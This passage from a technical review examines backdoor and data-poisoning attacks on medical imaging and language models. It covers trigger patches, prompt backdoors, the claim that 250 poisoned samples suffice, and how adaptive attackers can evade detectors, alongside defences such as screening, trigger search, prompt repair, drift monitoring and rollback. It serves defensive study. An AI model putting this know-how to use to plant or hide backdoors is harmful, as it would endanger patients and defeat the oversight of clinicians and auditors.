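The success rates are averages over runs in which each class in turn was the target. With two classes, a model unaffected by the trigger would average 50% if the rate is calculated over all images, because it assigns every image to one class or the other. BadNets, at 51.0%, therefore probably had no effect on MedCLIP, although the same patch worked almost perfectly on BiomedCLIP.

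The difference on MedCLIP suggests that the learned noise accounts for much of the attack's success. A frozen image encoder gives a triggered image the same embedding whatever the prompt is, so the noise has to move that embedding, as an adversarial perturbation does. The prompt moves the embeddings of the class descriptions toward it. A tester can separate the two effects by running the same triggered images with a prompt trained on clean data. If the model still assigns them to the target class, replacing the prompt won't stop the attack.

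The hospital would usually see normal accuracy. The exception is MedCLIP on MIMIC, where accuracy falls by 11 points, but the hospital could notice the drop only by comparing the prompt with a clean one. Training a clean prompt on the same few hundred samples takes little computing, and a hospital that did so would have little need for the contractor.

The pneumothorax flag has no prompt, so an attacker would target its 1,500 labelled films, adding a mark to some diseased films and labelling them healthy. The flag's 768 weights can learn to link the mark with the healthy label only if RAD-DINO's embeddings capture the mark. A pattern missing from the embeddings would therefore be useless, and a visible object such as a tube would work much better. A second radiologist who reads the films without seeing the labels would dispute every false label.

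### Do 100 to 500 samples suffice?

Abtahi and colleagues state that attackers can plant a backdoor in healthcare AI with 100 to 500 poisoned samples, regardless of the size of the dataset. Their example is 250 images in a million:

$$\frac{250}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.00025 = 0.025\%.$$

None of the five papers cited for the claim studied a clinical model. Two concern fine-tuning language models on instructions and on human feedback. Two describe older attacks on neural networks trained with labels. The summary table nevertheless lists these attacks under uses such as "Medical imaging interpretation". One row gives success rates for vision transformers but cites a paper from 2018, two years before vision transformers appeared, though the table also points to more references in an appendix.

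Of the five papers, only the fifth, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), studies self-supervised training. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text, each with a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase with 250 of these documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest.

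They also fine-tuned a language model on 1,000 to 100,000 harmless examples mixed with poisoned ones, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. They point out that earlier studies of fine-tuning had not varied the mix of clean and poisoned data. Those studies include both language-model papers that Abtahi and colleagues cite, so neither paper can show that dataset size is irrelevant.

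Souly and colleagues tested only three amounts of poisoned data, so the true threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents and could differ between model sizes. Further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor in one set of tests, but they did not check whether any backdoor would survive the safety training that commercial models go through. A hospital that freezes its encoder gets no such weakening, because the encoder's weights stay the same.

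For images, the best evidence comes from Carlini and Terzis. With 300 poisoned image-caption pairs, their backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and three million pairs. With 75, it kept its strength up to about a million pairs and weakened beyond that. Abtahi and colleagues cite this paper for backdoors that survive fine-tuning after training on unlabelled medical images, but it used captioned web images and tested the backdoor by comparing images with phrases and by training linear classifiers on a frozen encoder.

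| Study | Model | Clinical? | Poisoned samples | Varied the amount of clean data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Images without labels | No | About 650 | Not in the main test |
| Carlini and Terzis | Images with captions | No | 75 and 300 | Yes |
| Souly and colleagues | Language | No | 100, 250 and 500 | Yes |
| Jin and colleagues | Films matched with reports | Yes | 5% to 20% | No |
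| Hanif and colleagues | Prompt for a frozen model | Yes | 8 of 288 | No |

So the claim is well supported for language models with a planted phrase, fairly well for captioned images, and untested for clinical encoders.

A simple count suggests when it should hold. Suppose $n$ poisoned films carry the trigger with the attacker's answer, and $m$ ordinary films happen to carry the same mark with the right one. The mark then goes with the attacker's answer in a share

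$$\frac{n}{n+m}$$

of cases. An artificial square never occurs naturally, so $m$ is zero and a million extra clean films change nothing. But if the trigger is a marker found on 1% of ordinary films, 250 poisoned films make up 71% of those with the marker in a dataset of 10,000, and only 2.4% in a dataset of a million. Networks don't learn purely by counting, as the weakening with 75 pairs shows, but clean films that contradict the attacker should make the attack harder.

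This is a problem for the example that Abtahi and colleagues open with, in which 250 images make a model miss early lung cancer in certain demographic groups. The trigger is the patient's group, and the dataset contains many ordinary films from that group. If 100,000 of a million films come from the group and 2% of those show cancer, the training data include 2,000 correctly labelled cancers from the group against 250 false ones. The false ones might lower the model's sensitivity somewhat, but none of the five papers' results implies that they would make it reliably miss cancers in that group.

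A curator's defence depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of films. If an attack needed 1% of the data, inspecting 300 random films would give a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned film, whatever the size of the collection. If 250 films are enough, the same chance requires inspecting about 12,000 films in a collection of a million and 120,000 in one of ten million, and the person inspecting them still has to recognise the poisoned film on sight. Collecting more clean data helps only against an attack that needs a fixed share.

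Limits on how many films one person may add or alter without a second person's approval also have to be fixed numbers, because a percentage limit loosens as the collection grows. If only people who supply more than 0.1% of a million films are reviewed, one person can add 1,000 unexamined, four times what the attacker is supposed to need. Records of each film's origin also help. If all 250 of the attacker's films came from one of fifty hospitals that contributed equally, they are 1.25% of that hospital's 20,000, and a curator who had reason to suspect the hospital would need to inspect only about 240 of its films.

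## Detecting backdoors, repairing the model and monitoring it in use

Accuracy on clean films can't reveal a backdoor, because triggered films don't enter the calculation. If a share $q$ of the test films carry the trigger, the measured accuracy is

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{triggered}}.$$

A hospital that doesn't know the trigger has no triggered films to test, so $q$ is zero and so is the second term. Even if ten of 100,000 test films carried the trigger and the model got all ten wrong, accuracy would fall by no more than 0.01 percentage points. A backdoored model can even score higher than a clean one. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Hanif and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to BAPLe, gives examples. On a collection of pneumonia films, BiomedCLIP was 63.6% accurate with a backdoored prompt and 58.2% with a clean one, while the trigger worked 99.9% of the time.

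Defenders therefore look for side effects of the trigger. Their access and the amount of clean data they have determine which side effects they can look for.

| When | Method | Access needed | Clean data needed | Medical images in the tests below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Screen the images | The images | Examples of clean and altered images | No |
| During training | Find unusually dense groups of embeddings | The training run | Ten labelled images per category | No |
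| After training | Search the encoder for a trigger | The weights | A set of images, ideally from the training data | No |
| In use | Rebuild each image from its embedding | Embeddings | A large public image collection | No |
| In use | Cover each image step by step | Embeddings | None | No |
| After adaptation | Train a new prompt | The prompt and the model | A few dozen labelled images per class | Yes |

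### Screening images before training

RAD-DINO was trained on 882,775 X-rays, too many for people to check by hand, but a program could pick out suspicious ones. In *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, Gupta and Passerone (2026) turned each image into an embedding with ImageBind, a large public encoder, and trained a simple classifier to separate clean images from altered ones. They started with 500 photographs of each kind. Their best classifier made no mistakes, even when it was trained on 100 of the images and tested on the other 900.

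A detector that raises no false alarms on about 450 clean images could still have a false alarm rate of up to 0.7%. At that rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 6,000 of RAD-DINO's films.

A bigger problem is that none of the images the study counted as poisoned carried a trigger. They contained adversarial perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, or about 25 brightness steps, designed to fool an already trained classifier. The study did not train an encoder on them to see whether they did any harm. There is no reason to expect a detector trained to recognise this kind of noise to flag an ordinary photograph with a small square pasted on it. The detector was also less reliable on a subtler perturbation that it hadn't seen in training. The study shows that screening can require few resources, but it provides very little evidence about detecting backdoors.

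PatchSearch, an older method, addresses the actual threat of poisoned training data. It trains an encoder on the suspect data, uses it to find patches that look like triggers, removes the images that contain them and trains again. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) report that PatchSearch found only 23.1% of the images poisoned with the square trigger from Saha and colleagues' attack. Adding a classifier trained with 10,000 clean images raised this to 98.3%. PatchSearch looks for visible patches, so it would miss a faint pattern over the whole film.

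Chen and colleagues also compared defences when only 1% of the images were poisoned and each method could discard up to a tenth of the data. Almost all failed. Two, including the researchers' own, cut attack success to 10% or less, but only for the attack that uses false captions. Discarding a tenth of RAD-DINO's images would remove about 88,000, and if 1% of the full set were poisoned, at least nine in ten of those removed would be clean.

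### Watching the embeddings form

A developer can also look for poisoned images while the encoder is learning. These images often end up unusually close together in the representation, because the encoder responds to the trigger they share more than to anything else in them. To find them, *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance $d_k$ from each embedding to its $k$-th nearest neighbour after each pass through the data, then ranks the images by density, $1/d_k$.

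Some clean images are tightly packed too, so the program compares the densest ones with ten known clean images from each category. A clean image usually lies near at least one category, while a poisoned one tends to be far from all of them. The program keeps the images it flags in repeated passes, then adds others with similar embeddings.

Removing these images from the data is not enough, since the encoder has already learned from them. DIFT first fine-tunes the encoder to push their embeddings apart, then resumes training on the remaining images. When the researchers skipped the fine-tuning in one test, the attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time.

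The table shows results for encoders trained with SimCLR and attacked with a faint pattern that covers the whole image. The older defence removes dense groups after training and then retrains.

| Photographs | Attack success, no defence | Older defence | DIFT | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.0% | 47.4% | 2.0% | 87.4% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 96.2% | 74.7% | 0.7% | 49.4% | 48.1% |
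| ImageNet-100 | 49.1% | 37.1% | 5.3% | 50.2% | 45.9% |

These are good results, but 1% of the images were poisoned in every test. If an attacker needed only 250 films, those films would make up 0.03% of RAD-DINO's training set, about 35 times less. Medical archives also contain dense groups of clean images. For example, a patient in intensive care may have a nearly identical chest film every morning for weeks. The comparison with known clean images might show that these films are harmless, but nobody has checked. A hospital that downloads a finished encoder can't use DIFT.

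### Searching a finished encoder for a trigger

An auditor with the weights can try to reconstruct the trigger. DECREE, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorIDS*, describe as the first method for detecting a backdoored encoder, searches for a patch $t$ that makes different images look alike to the encoder. In simplified form, it lowers

$$-\operatorname{average}_{i,j}\ \text{sim}\big(f(x_i \oplus t),\, f(x_j \oplus t)\big) + \lambda\,\text{size}(t),$$

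where $x_i \oplus t$ is image $i$ with the patch added and $\lambda$ sets the price of a larger patch. Any encoder will give two images similar embeddings if the same patch covers most of both. In a backdoored encoder a small patch is enough, so a small result is the warning sign.

A shortcut the encoder has learned could produce the same sign. For example, an encoder that reacts strongly to lettering might yield a small patch that resembles a letter, even though nobody planted a backdoor. The auditor would want to know about the shortcut too, but it isn't evidence of an attack.

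In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, DECREE detected 76.7% of triggered images for the attack that used false captions, but only 0.1% for three other attacks, including the one by Saha and colleagues. The comparison is somewhat unfair because DECREE is designed to judge whole encoders, not to sort images. Even so, a clean result from one trigger search is weak evidence that an encoder is safe.

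### Checking each image as it arrives

A hospital can leave a suspect encoder in place and check the incoming films, much as Alber and colleagues checked a language model's answers. Chen and colleagues check images by training a generator to redraw them from the suspect encoder's embeddings, then using a second encoder, DINOv2, to compare each redrawn image with the original. In their tests with bananas as the attacker's target, the generator should draw some sort of dog from a clean photograph of a dog, but may draw a banana if the trigger has been added.

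Across seven attacks, the method found between 75.5% and 98.0% of triggered images. The paper reports the share of flagged images that had a trigger, but not the false alarm rate. If half the test images had a trigger, as seems likely from the scores, the method wrongly flagged between 8% and 23% of clean images.

The researchers also tested the method against an attacker who knew how it worked and altered the triggered images to defeat it, a test few such papers include. The AUROC fell to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images raised it to 0.90, but this attacker hadn't planned for the noise.

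Chest films would be a harder test than images of bananas, because the generator would have to reproduce a film accurately enough to preserve the thin edge of a collapsed lung. DINOv2 would also be a poor choice of second encoder for the pneumothorax flag, because RAD-DINO started from DINOv2's weights and could have inherited the same flaw.

BackdoorIDS detects triggers in images without a generator, a second encoder or clean images. It divides an image into 256 patches, covers them one after another in random order and records the embedding at each step, stopping when three quarters of the image is hidden. The embedding of a clean image changes gradually as detail disappears. If the image contains a trigger, the embedding hardly changes at first because the encoder responds only to the trigger. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the embedding changes abruptly to reflect the rest of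 the image.

To detect the jump, the program multiplies the average distance among the first five embeddings by a factor $s$ and uses the result as the radius for clustering the whole sequence. It raises an alarm if it finds more than one cluster. For example, with $s = 50$ and an average distance of 0.001, the radius is 0.05, so a jump of 0.3 splits the sequence. A clean image with an average distance of 0.01 gets a radius of 0.5, and its small steps stay in one cluster.

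The table compares BackdoorIDS with DeDe, an older method that rebuilds the image from its embedding and measures the error.

| Attack | BackdoorIDS, detected | BackdoorIDS, false alarms | DeDe, detected | DeDe, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8% | 17.4% | 89.0% | 18.5% |
| DRUPE | 82.8% | 19.2% | 69.9% | 20.9% |
| BadCLIP, convolutional encoder | 93.1% | 28.4% | 70.2% | 25.3% |
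| BadCLIP, transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 55.1% | 28.0% |
| BadVision | 97.0% | 23.8% | 7.0% | 29.7% |

The misses against DRUPE matter less than they seem to, because the trigger worked on only 49% of the images that BackdoorIDS missed, compared with 90% of those it caught. The false alarms are more serious. Huang and colleagues say that measuring the first distances over more steps can bring false alarms close to zero while still catching more triggers than the older methods. They set $s$ by hand, to 5 for small encoders and 50 for large ones. A hospital could tune $s$ on its own clean films to limit false alarms, but without knowing the trigger it couldn't measure how many attacks the new setting would miss.

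On chest films, most false alarms might come from patients with chest tubes. RAD-DINO makes these tubes easy to detect, and if a tube dominates a film's embedding, covering the tube could cause the same jump as covering a trigger.

### Ten triggers in 100,000 scans

A detector that caught 95% of triggered scans and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones would be far better than any of these. A hospital might run it on 100,000 scans, of which ten carry a trigger.

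| | Scans | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With a trigger | 10 | 9.5 |
| Without a trigger | 99,990 | 999.9 |

It raises about 1,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 true ones, so about 0.9% of its alarms are correct. BackdoorIDS's false alarm rates would produce 17,000 to 28,000 false alarms.

A thousand false alarms may still be tolerable, because if the 100,000 scans are a year's work, someone has to look at only about three flagged scans a day. That person can recognise a white square but not a faint pattern, so most alarms need a second test. A second detector with the same error rates would cut the false alarms to about ten and keep nine of the true ones, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Two detectors that both react to chest tubes, for example, would make many of the same mistakes.

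An auditor who only wants to know whether the model has a backdoor doesn't need to find every triggered scan. Nine scans with the same odd mark and the same unexpected result would be enough to start an investigation.

### Repairing a backdoored prompt

BAPLe++ is the only one of these defence studies to test medical models. Hanif and colleagues planted BAPLe's backdoor in four models that match images with text. They tested MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP on three collections of chest X-rays, and the pathology models PLIP and QuiltNet on three collections of tissue images.

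In tests, a backdoored prompt could still work when copied to a different model together with the trigger made for it. When prompts were moved from MedCLIP to BiomedCLIP, the attack success rate stayed within ten percentage points of that for a prompt made for BiomedCLIP. In the other direction, the attack weakened considerably. BiomedCLIP may be easier to fool, since BadNets, an older attack that uses a fixed patch, also had a success rate of at least 94% on it and at most 51% on MedCLIP. Between the two pathology models, transfer was about equal in both directions but depended on the images. It was strongest on DigestPath, a collection of digestive tissue images, but accuracy on images without the trigger dropped substantially there, which a hospital might notice.

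The repair, called DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small set of clean labelled images while pushing it away from the suspect one. Let $e_i$ be the text embedding of class $i$ under the new prompt and $e'_i$ the one under the suspect prompt. The training lowers

$$L = L_{\text{class}} - \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} \lVert e_i - e'_i \rVert^2,$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error and $c$ the number of classes. Moving the class embeddings elsewhere is meant to break their alignment with triggered images. The image and text encoders don't change.

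The researchers compared this with simple treatments of the incoming image, including blurring and strong JPEG compression, which need no labels or access to the model.

| Model and images | Attack success, no defence | Blur | JPEG | New prompt | Clean accuracy, before → after new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 | 0.996 | 0.599 | 0.551 | 0.051 | 0.813 → 0.833 |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 0.995 | 0.518 | 0.460 | 0.334 | 0.610 → 0.680 |
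| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 0.991 | 0.556 | 0.503 | 0.192 | 0.472 → 0.505 |
| BiomedCLIP, COVID-19 | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.544 | 0.841 → 0.834 |
| BiomedCLIP, RSNA18 | 0.999 | 0.733 | 0.794 | 0.308 | 0.636 → 0.577 |
| BiomedCLIP, MIMIC | 0.996 | 0.821 | 0.837 | 0.425 | 0.368 → 0.359 |
| PLIP, Kather | 0.982 | 0.662 | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.878 → 0.943 |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 0.964 | 0.864 | 0.742 | 0.466 | 0.834 → 0.837 |
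| PLIP, DigestPath | 0.968 | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.369 | 0.902 → 0.907 |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 0.955 | 0.543 | 0.453 | 0.666 | 0.893 → 0.962 |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 0.905 | 0.833 | 0.687 | 0.516 | 0.810 → 0.869 |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 0.820 | 0.711 | 0.602 | 0.664 | 0.903 → 0.905 |

The new prompt beat blurring and compression in ten of the twelve rows, and it usually raised clean accuracy too. But some of these results fall short of a repair. The attack success rate excludes images that already belong to the target class, so on a two-class task a model that ignored the trigger would score roughly its ordinary error rate. For BiomedCLIP on COVID-19 films, that error rate is about 0.17, far below the attack success rate of 0.544 that remained. MedCLIP's attack success rate of 0.051 is lower than its own error rate, so the trigger may still have affected its predictions, but by pushing them away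 from the target class.

Some of the attack probably survives because the trigger's noise works through the frozen image encoder, which a new prompt leaves as it was.

A hospital would also want to know how DePLe compares with simply training a fresh prompt on clean images. The main results compare the two on clean accuracy but don't include the attack success of a fresh prompt. The large gains in clean accuracy on Kather disappeared without the push away from the suspect prompt.

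Hanif and colleagues left adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker who expected compression could account for it when designing the trigger, as with the filters discussed earlier, and one who expected DePLe could design the trigger to work with many prompts. In the study, BAPLe's triggered images also did not collapse into a single cluster, so methods that look only at image embeddings, such as those that search for dense groups, may miss this kind of backdoor.

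### Testing the model that patients will meet

In 2025 and 2026, researchers designed some backdoors to escape inspection or to appear only after fine-tuning (for example, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026, *Poison-then-Hide*). A clean result for a downloaded encoder therefore doesn't show that the model a hospital builds from it is clean. The auditor has to repeat the tests on the final version, with its fine-tuned weights, adapter, prompt, classifier and alarm threshold, using films compressed and resized as they are in daily use. Any later change to these parts requires retesting.

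The pneumothorax flag is a relatively easy case because RAD-DINO stays frozen. Its checksum shows that the encoder hasn't changed since the auditor tested it, so a yearly update of the classifier requires retesting the whole flag but not searching the encoder again.

### Watching for drift

Once the flag is in use, the hospital can catch accidental changes with a fixed set of a few hundred films. It stores their embeddings and scores, runs the same films through the system every night and compares the results, which should differ only by rounding. Any larger difference means someone has altered the software, the weights or the way the system prepares images.

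New patients' films need a statistical comparison. The simplest measure of drift is the distance between the average embedding this month and the average in a reference period:

$$D = \lVert \bar z_{\text{now}} - \bar z_{\text{ref}} \rVert.$$

To learn how large $D$ gets by chance, the hospital repeatedly splits the reference films at random and measures the distance between the halves, allowing for differences in the number of films. It should also calculate $w \cdot (\bar z_{\text{now}} - \bar z_{\text{ref}})$, the resulting change in the flag's average score, because an embedding can drift without affecting the flag.

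Tracking drift in the average embedding works well for detecting a new scanner. If the scanner makes a fifth of the films and shifts their embeddings by 0.5, the average moves by 0.1. But this drift can't reveal a backdoor that someone uses on only ten films a year out of 100,000. Suppose films typically lie at a distance of 1 from the average, and the trigger also moves an embedding by 1. The ten triggered films then move the average by at most 0.0001, while chance alone moves it by about 0.003.

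### Comparing versions and independent models

Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing the outputs of successive model versions. For a radiology system that its developers retrain regularly, they would keep the last two versions running beside the current one. If the current version's outputs start to differ from those of the earlier versions for one group of patients, radiologists review those cases. This would reveal a poisoned update only if the earlier versions were clean. If all three versions of a pneumothorax flag shared one backdoored encoder, their outputs could match perfectly.

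Ordinary disagreement limits what a comparison of model versions can detect. Abtahi and colleagues put it at 3% to 5% of cases even among expert radiologists, and would alert staff only to a significant departure from a hospital's usual pattern. If two versions normally disagree on 4% of films, they would disagree on about 40 of 1,000 films from one patient group, give or take 6. An update that reversed the result for another 30 would stand out. Ten triggered films among 100,000 would add ten disagreements to about 4,000, too few to notice against chance variation of about 62. The method is therefore better at detecting poisoning that harms a whole group than at detecting a rare trigger.

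A new version can also disagree with the old one because it has improved. To find the cause of a disagreement, the researchers propose adding models from other makers through a framework called MEDLEY, which runs different models in parallel and shows clinicians the minority answers as well as the consensus. If models from several makers agree with each other but differ from older versions, medical practice has probably changed. If one maker's model differs from the rest, it needs investigating, although it may be the only one that is right.

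MEDLEY has not been validated for this purpose. Abtahi and colleagues describe their configurations as theoretical and list the number of alerts, the false alarm rate and the amount of computing required as open questions. The original proof of concept, *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (2025), used language models on synthetic cases, and they gave an average of 8.5 different diagnoses per case. With that much variation, an alarm triggered by any disagreement would sound in most cases. Models that answer only "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" would disagree less, but the number of false alerts would still have to be measured.

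Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on photographs in *The Platonic Defense*. They trained a small network to check whether a suspect encoder's embedding of an image fits the embeddings that several trusted encoders give the same image. The network separated triggered from clean images with an average AUROC of 0.94 across seven backdoors. The average was only 0.76 against five kinds of adversarial perturbation, perhaps because these can also distort the trusted encoders' embeddings.

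Models from different makers aren't necessarily independent. Two products may contain the same encoder, and both Wang and colleagues' fixed pattern and BAPLe's prompts carried over from one model to another. Before relying on disagreement between models, a hospital should compare their ledgers for shared weights and training data. It could build a second pneumothorax flag on an unrelated encoder with little effort. The second flag might expose a backdoor in RAD-DINO, but if both classifiers were trained on the same 1,500 films, false labels on those films would cause errors in both.

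### Rolling back

The hospital needs an earlier version of the model to return to when the evidence against the current one is strong enough. Along with the old encoder file, it has to store the classifier, threshold, any prompt and the image-preparation software used with that encoder, each with its checksum, and rehearse the switch before an emergency. It should also decide in advance who may order a rollback and on what evidence, because the people on duty will otherwise be reluctant to turn off a system that seems to work.

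An earlier version helps only if it predates the poisoning. If RAD-DINO itself is suspect, so is every version of the flag, and the safe fallback is for radiologists to read the films without it.

Rolling back the model protects future patients, but the suspect version may have missed cases in scans it already scored. If it ran for six months at 100,000 scans a year, it scored about 50,000. The hospital can rescore these with a version it trusts and ask radiologists to reread the scans on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 4%, radiologists would reread about 2,000 scans. The hospital can do this only if the system recorded which version produced each score.
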